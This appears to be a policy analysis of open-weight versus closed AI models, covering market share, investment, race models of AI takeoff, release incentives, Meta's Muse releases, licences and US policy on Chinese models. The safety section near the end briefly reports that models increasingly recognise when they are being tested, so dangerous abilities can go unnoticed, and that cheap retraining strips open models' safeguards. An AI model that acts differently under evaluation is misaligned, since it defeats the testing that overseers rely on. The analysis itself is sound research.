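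A similar calculation roughly estimates the pressure from open models. If every closed developer stopped improving while the open alternative kept advancing at the frontier's usual speed, each closed developer would lose about 41% of its share in a year. The capability gap between the best closed and best open-weight models roughly halved between early 2024 and May 2026, and with the smaller gap the loss would be about 66%.

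Neither figure is a good measure of open-weight competition. The researchers estimated the size of the open alternative from what remained after they counted the paid models, which was free services and models they couldn't match to benchmark data. Open developers would also probably slow down if closed ones stopped, since some train on closed models' answers.

Zhang and colleagues find that a stronger rival reduces the profit from improving one's own model, except for a model with more than 68% of the market. This supports the worry that open releases discourage leading laboratories from investing. But developers also lose market share when they fall behind. In the study, a developer that falls slightly behind equal rivals drops from 27% of the market to 14%, while one that gets equally far ahead rises to 46%. A laboratory facing stronger open models might therefore spend more to stay ahead,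 or give up trying. The study doesn't estimate which response open releases make more likely.

Rapid loss of share also means that a developer has to recover a model's cost quickly. At a 60% profit margin, and with revenue growing about as fast as at the largest developers, a version needs annualised revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within a month of launch. However, some of this spending outlasts the model, because the developer can reuse data, methods and infrastructure. The study estimates that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by 39% to 50% a year, much more slowly than a single version loses share.

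So far, investment has not fallen. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 0.34 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out and 13.2 trillion in July 2026, though their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. Demand grew so fast that other models could take most of the market without reducing use of the leaders' models. Investment might have grown even faster without open models, but there is no sign of that in these figures.

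### How investors reacted to open releases

Share prices show which companies investors thought would suffer. Taboga compared prices around the two releases:

| Company or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | no data | −35.1% |

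DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and Taboga thinks investors concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. Nvidia's later revenue suggests they were wrong. K3 was not nearly as cheap, since running it through the Intelligence Index cost only 29% less than running GPT-5.6 Sol. After its release, shares fell most at other Chinese laboratories, including Z.ai, which also publishes its weights. Shares in Alibaba, which has many other businesses, fell only 0.7%. An open release may therefore do more financial damage to other followers than to the leaders.

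These are raw price changes over one or two trading days. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating, so Taboga does not treat the changes as effects of the releases.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines more releases, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, from late 2022 to 2025. It tracks the yields on US government bonds (the annual return investors receive) from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields on 30-year bonds rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around open releases and fell by 0.13 to 0.18 around closed ones. The difference between the two is statistically significant, but the rise around open releases is only borderline significant.

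Bond yields reflect the whole economy, so they can't show whether investors expected the leading laboratories to speed up. Investors may expect open models to lead more companies to borrow and invest, which would push yields up, or they may expect different effects on economic growth. The releases were so frequent that an average trading day falls within about two of the 31-day windows, so the method has to assume that the effects simply add up. Share prices of large American technology companies, which would be more relevant here, showed no consistent difference between open and closed releases.

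### Could complete openness slow the race?

In theory, sharing everything could make the leaders slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of commercial leadership but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three.

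The 18 months for a race is an assumption of the model, not a prediction. Gan took the figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the importance of arriving early so that the laboratories would choose that pace. The model then calculates that they would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest.

The difference depends on how much safety each month of delay has to buy. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month. Under a common rule, the laboratories accept a month's delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least *r*, their monthly discount rate of 0.25%. A racing laboratory demands a reduction of at least

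$$Nr + \kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi$$

There are three laboratories (*N* = 3), half of the industry's value goes to the winner (π = 0.5), and κ = 0.075 measures how much a month's head start helps. *Nr* is 0.75% because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it causes. The contest for leadership adds another 7.5%, bringing the total to about 8.3%, or 33 times the level under a common rule. A racing laboratory therefore rejects many delays that would benefit the three together.

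If all three laboratories publish every finding immediately, none can get ahead, so the 7.5% disappears. They also advance together, so one laboratory's extra research brings its own arrival forward by only a third as much as before. That laboratory still counts only a third of the added hazard, so the two effects cancel and *Nr* falls to *r*. The laboratories then choose the same pace as under a common rule.

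| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or complete and immediate sharing | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% also comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario. If the probability in a race were 25%, the model's timing formula would give about 48 months instead of 69 under a common rule.

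Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of complete sharing. A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start until it publishes. With Gan's figures, a three-month lead over two equal rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33% to about 39%, and a six-month lead raises it to 44%, so some of the incentive to race returns.

A bigger problem for the argument is that leading laboratories can read what others publish while keeping their own best methods secret. This gives them better methods without reducing their reason to race. Such one-sided openness is closer to how the industry works, and it could speed up progress at the frontier.

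Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which could use the published findings without sharing their own. This omission matters because most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, while the leading closed laboratories are American.

An ordinary open release could intensify the race by helping another laboratory join. In the model, adding a fourth laboratory raises the required reduction in hazard from 8.3% to 10.6% and shortens the takeoff period to 14.6 months. But this assumes that another laboratory adds no hazard at a given pace. If each one adds its own fixed amount of hazard, a fourth no longer makes the others speed up.

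The model also omits the productivity gains from compounding. It averages the laboratories' research instead of adding it up, so three laboratories that share everything learn no faster than one. If they could pool their work without duplication and still spent 50% of their computing on research, the formula would give about 12.5 months instead of 18. In the model, they would respond by cutting their research until they were back at the slower pace. Real laboratories might not, because better AI models also bring in more customers, and Gan leaves out that income.

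### Who gains time from a release?

The effect of a release on any group depends on what the group could have obtained without it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies this idea to models that could help both attackers and defenders. Suppose a group finds substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of λ per year. The probability that it still has none after *t* years is *e*^−λ*t*, so releasing the model adds

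$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

to the group's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, the attackers would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it delays the defenders more. It can still be the better policy, because it also keeps the model from less skilled attackers who have no other way to get one.

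Commey does not model the pace of AI development, but the same reasoning applies to laboratories. Suppose a leading laboratory would take three months on average to find a certain method by itself, and a follower would take two years. Six months after another developer publishes the method, there is only a 14% chance that the leader would still have lacked it without the release, compared with 78% for the follower. These figures are invented, but they show how one release can help both laboratories, and the follower much more. The release would probably speed up the leader's overall progress by less than three months, because the leader works on many methods at once.

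Nobody has measured the real rates. According to Commey, anyone reviewing a release should estimate how long each group would take to get an adequate substitute, how much capability the release would add over a stated period, and how many people would gain access for the first time. If selected defenders get the model early, the reviewer also needs to know how many systems they protect and how quickly they can act. The reviewer should separately estimate how much misuse built-in safeguards deter and how much legitimate work they obstruct.

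Without these measurements, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of the combinations when the inputs varied over narrow ranges, and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones.

The most useful missing figure for judging whether open releases speed up the leading laboratories is how long those laboratories would have taken to develop the published methods themselves. Their internal records of when similar projects started and finished could provide a reasonable estimate, but the laboratories have not released these records.

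## What decides whether developers keep releasing?

Open releases can build on one another only while developers keep making them. A company that publishes a model's weights pays for the training and then lets competitors sell access to the model. The company recovers little of that money directly, since open models earn only a small share of AI revenue. Developers therefore need another reason to publish, and they may stop if that reason disappears.

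### Why companies give models away

The most common explanation in research on open-source software is that a free product helps sell a paid one. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, applies this explanation to Nvidia, which sells more chips when more companies run models of any kind. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October 2026. Amazon presumably has a similar motive for Ergo, since it rents out the computers that run such models.

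Companies may also hope that outsiders will improve a model, although Jamison and Yu found only weak evidence that this happens. In a study of LLaMA, Habibi reviews several other motives. A release can display technical skill, which helps with recruiting, or set a standard that others build on. Companies that depend on a powerful supplier may also support a free alternative to weaken that supplier.

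Chinese laboratories have an additional reason to keep releasing, according to Interconnects, because they need to be seen keeping up with the frontier to raise money and attract users.

Habibi also points to older industries in which competitors shared inventions. Nineteenth-century iron-makers in Britain's Cleveland district freely exchanged improvements to blast furnaces. Such companies were often small and could afford little research of their own. The Chinese laboratories that borrow one another's designs are more like them in that respect than Meta is.

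### A large lead makes an open release less likely

Habibi treats the decision as a choice between faster improvement and immediate income. To test this, he compared 86 language models using

$$y = \alpha + \beta\,(Q - Q^*) + \gamma X + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is 1 if the developer released the model openly and 0 otherwise. *Q* is the model's MMLU score, *Q*\* is the score of the best open model at the time, and *X* describes the developer. The estimates of β range from −0.010 to −0.011, so a model that scores 10 points above the best open model is 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly than one that matches it.

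For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than others to release a model openly. Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, which made them about as open as the non-profits.

A model's absolute score had no detectable effect on whether developers released it once Habibi controlled for its lead. The score should have mattered if developers had withheld models mainly because capable ones are dangerous. This is only weak evidence against the safety explanation, because the margin of error allows an effect of about 6 percentage points for every 10 points of score, and models of that period posed fewer dangers than current ones.

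A company that plans to charge for a model can justify spending more on it. Its business plan may therefore produce its lead, and the lead may not be what causes it to keep the model closed.

### The inverted U

Habibi's theory also predicts that medium-sized companies will be the most open, measuring size by a company's share of all the applications that could use the model. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a company owns a share *s* of the applications and outside developers own the rest. If the company publishes its model, it gains their improvements, which are worth more the more applications it has. But it loses the fees they would have paid. Its net gain is

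$$(1-s)(bs-c)$$

where *b* measures the value of outside improvements and *c* the lost fees. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, a company with 10% of the applications loses 0.9 by publishing. One with 60% gains 1.6. One with 95% gains only 0.4, because few outsiders remain to contribute.

Patents suggest that even the largest companies are on the rising side of this curve. Habibi counted the technical categories that appear in patent applications on language generation. IBM's applications fell into 25% of these categories, while those of Google, Microsoft and Meta each fell into 11% to 13%. The data therefore can't show whether openness falls again among companies that dominate a market.

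### Do the releases of 2025 and 2026 fit?

The best models' MMLU scores are now too close together for any of them to lead by 10 points, so Habibi's figure can't be applied directly to recent releases. Other tests can at least show whether a model was ahead of the best open-weight rival when its developer decided how to release it.

| Model | Access | Compared with the best open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
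| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Open weights | 5 points behind on the ECI |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 4 points ahead on the ECI |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open weights | Ahead, and third among all models on the Intelligence Index |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Open weights | 9 points behind Kimi K3 on a coding test |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Closed | 31 points ahead on the Progress Index |
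| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Open weights | 14 points behind on the Progress Index |

The American releases fit the pattern, since OpenAI, Meta and Amazon gave away models that already had a strong free competitor. Kimi K3 doesn't fit, because it was clearly ahead of other open models and Moonshot has few applications of its own to improve. Both parts of Habibi's theory would have predicted that Moonshot would keep the model closed.

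Moonshot may publish its models' weights because it would earn less than OpenAI from a closed model, as many foreign companies don't want to send their data to a Chinese supplier. It still keeps some of that income by selling access before it publishes the weights and by requiring large hosting companies to negotiate terms. Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba, release some models openly and keep others closed.

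### Meta's move from Llama to Muse Spark and back

Meta changed policy twice within a year. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his July 2025 essay, in which he dwelt on the risks of superintelligence.

In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights (The Decoder, *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*). At first Meta offered API access only to selected partners, which Fortune (2026) considered even more restrictive than Meta's rivals' paid services. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

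In August, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would return to open releases, and the company published the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer at the same time. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him explaining that Meta could resume open releases now that its new AI division was running. Meta followed with Muse Spark Open on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

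Muse Spark Open is a version of a model that Meta had been selling since August. By October, three Chinese open models had beaten it on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 coding test, although it led them on a test of using software tools (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

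This is close to what Habibi's theory predicts, since Meta opened a model after its lead had gone and kept the better one closed. Wang also wants open development to centre on the United States and welcomes Chinese developers using the model, which suggests Meta hopes to set a standard.

If other companies do the same, open releases will continue but will usually be slightly less advanced than the developer's best work. They would still help followers, but would do less to advance the frontier, because leading laboratories would seldom find anything in the weights that they couldn't already match.

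### Licences that charge large hosts

New licences let a developer keep some of the income it would otherwise lose by publishing. Riley reports that any company selling Muse Spark Open as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Kimi K3's licence sets the same threshold. Developers who adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into their own software pay nothing, but they must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and may not use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure. Muse Glimmer, by contrast, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

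These terms should do little harm to compounding, because they mainly affect hosts and leave researchers free to train the model further. They could raise prices, though, since competition among hosts is one reason open models are cheap. They could also give developers a reason to keep publishing models.

Bans on particular uses are harder to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's earlier open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

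European law gives developers a smaller incentive to release models openly. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but only if they pose no systemic risk. Muse Spark Open may not qualify, given its size and the commercial limits in its licence.

Licences don't settle who pays for training. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight laboratories to run short of money first, possibly before the end of 2026, and to release weaker models three to nine months later. Because of that delay, Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong results in November don't refute the prediction. Interconnects also expects governments and other large users to start funding open models to avoid depending on one company.

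### The American debate over Chinese open models

Governments can also affect the supply by restricting releases or making them less useful. In 2025, US officials considered several measures against Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists a trade blacklist known as the Entity List, supply-chain rules, an official warning, and an order making American hosts liable for security breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all these measures.

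Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026. Its combination of strong coding, low cost and few safeguards alarmed national security officials, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Senior members of the administration discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

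The industry split largely along commercial lines. According to the same account, OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed, pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the restrictions would entrench the two companies and lobbied against them. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, publicly defended open models, and an alliance that Nvidia had started for open security tools grew to more than 230 members. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support a ban.

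Habibi's theory predicts that a company far ahead of open models may want to hold them back, for example through regulation. But a company that feared misuse would lobby for similar rules, so the lobbying alone doesn't show which motive a company has.

The administration backed off, at least for now. By late July it was defending open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In August it completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models once developers have released them.

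Congress has since considered narrower limits. As of mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation, and two proposals had not become law:

- **The China FIREWALL Act**, introduced in the House of Representatives on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them.
- **Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill** would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and models "substantially derived" from theirs.

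The second proposal counts distillation as derivation, so it could cover more models than it appears to. Depending on how officials interpret "substantially", the Defense Department might be barred from using an American model trained on the web text that Nvidia rephrased with Alibaba's Qwen3. Developers who hope to sell to the government would then have a reason to avoid Chinese releases at every stage of training.

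A rule on chips may affect the supply of models more directly. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to data centres abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department aims to stop companies based in China and other "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licences, and companies with pending deals have 90 days to get them. The rule doesn't mention releasing weights, but most leading open models come from Chinese laboratories, which would have less computing power to train the next ones.

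Chinese restrictions on publishing weights would matter even more, for the same reason. China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, cover both open and closed models. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues described them as mostly about content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less about the risks specific to advanced models.

### Is it safe to release the weights?

The safety case for restricting release starts from the fact that nobody can recall an open model. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can change the model or shut it down, but copies of an open model stay in use.

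Users can also remove an open model's safeguards with a little cheap further training. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. They acknowledge that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but argue that waiting to learn from such misuse would mean suffering serious harm first.

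Testing before release is also becoming less reliable. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. They also report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such safeguards are much less effective for open-weight models. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, but this doesn't stop others from retraining the model.

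The main reply is that restriction concentrates power. In Meta's August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg imagines a court in which only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win even when in the wrong, but the trial would be fair if everyone had such a lawyer. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, arguing that defenders with wide access to capable models will find and fix weaknesses and will have more computing power than attackers.

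The analogy is weaker for security than for lawsuits. An attacker needs only one unrepaired system, while defenders have to repair them all, which takes time even with good tools. It is weaker still for biological weapons, because nobody can patch the human body. Zuckerberg admits that few precedents exist for judging that risk, but notes that criminals have been able to get harmful compounds for decades and that these have rarely caused serious trouble. Platformer observes that the essay's proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. Meta itself doesn't fully follow the essay's argument, since it has kept Muse Wonder closed, partly for security reasons.

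Another reply is that some safety research needs the weights, so restricting all capable open models would hold that research back too. Restricting only the most dangerous ones would hold back much less research, as long as researchers could use slightly weaker models instead.

Restrictions might also fail to keep models out. Interconnects argues that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running it for millions of users, so if one country forbids releasing such models, another will probably release them. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would remove the weights from the internet. The argument is weaker for cloud companies, which a government can supervise and which most organisations need to run a model as large as K3.

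Some proposals would make release depend on test results. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only after showing that its risks are manageable, and to offer partial access to models that fall short. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would let any model, open or closed, into the American market if it passed tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Testers of open-weight models would first need to try removing the safeguards, since some users will. The market test would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate only if they want American customers, and regulators could not use it to withdraw a model already published.
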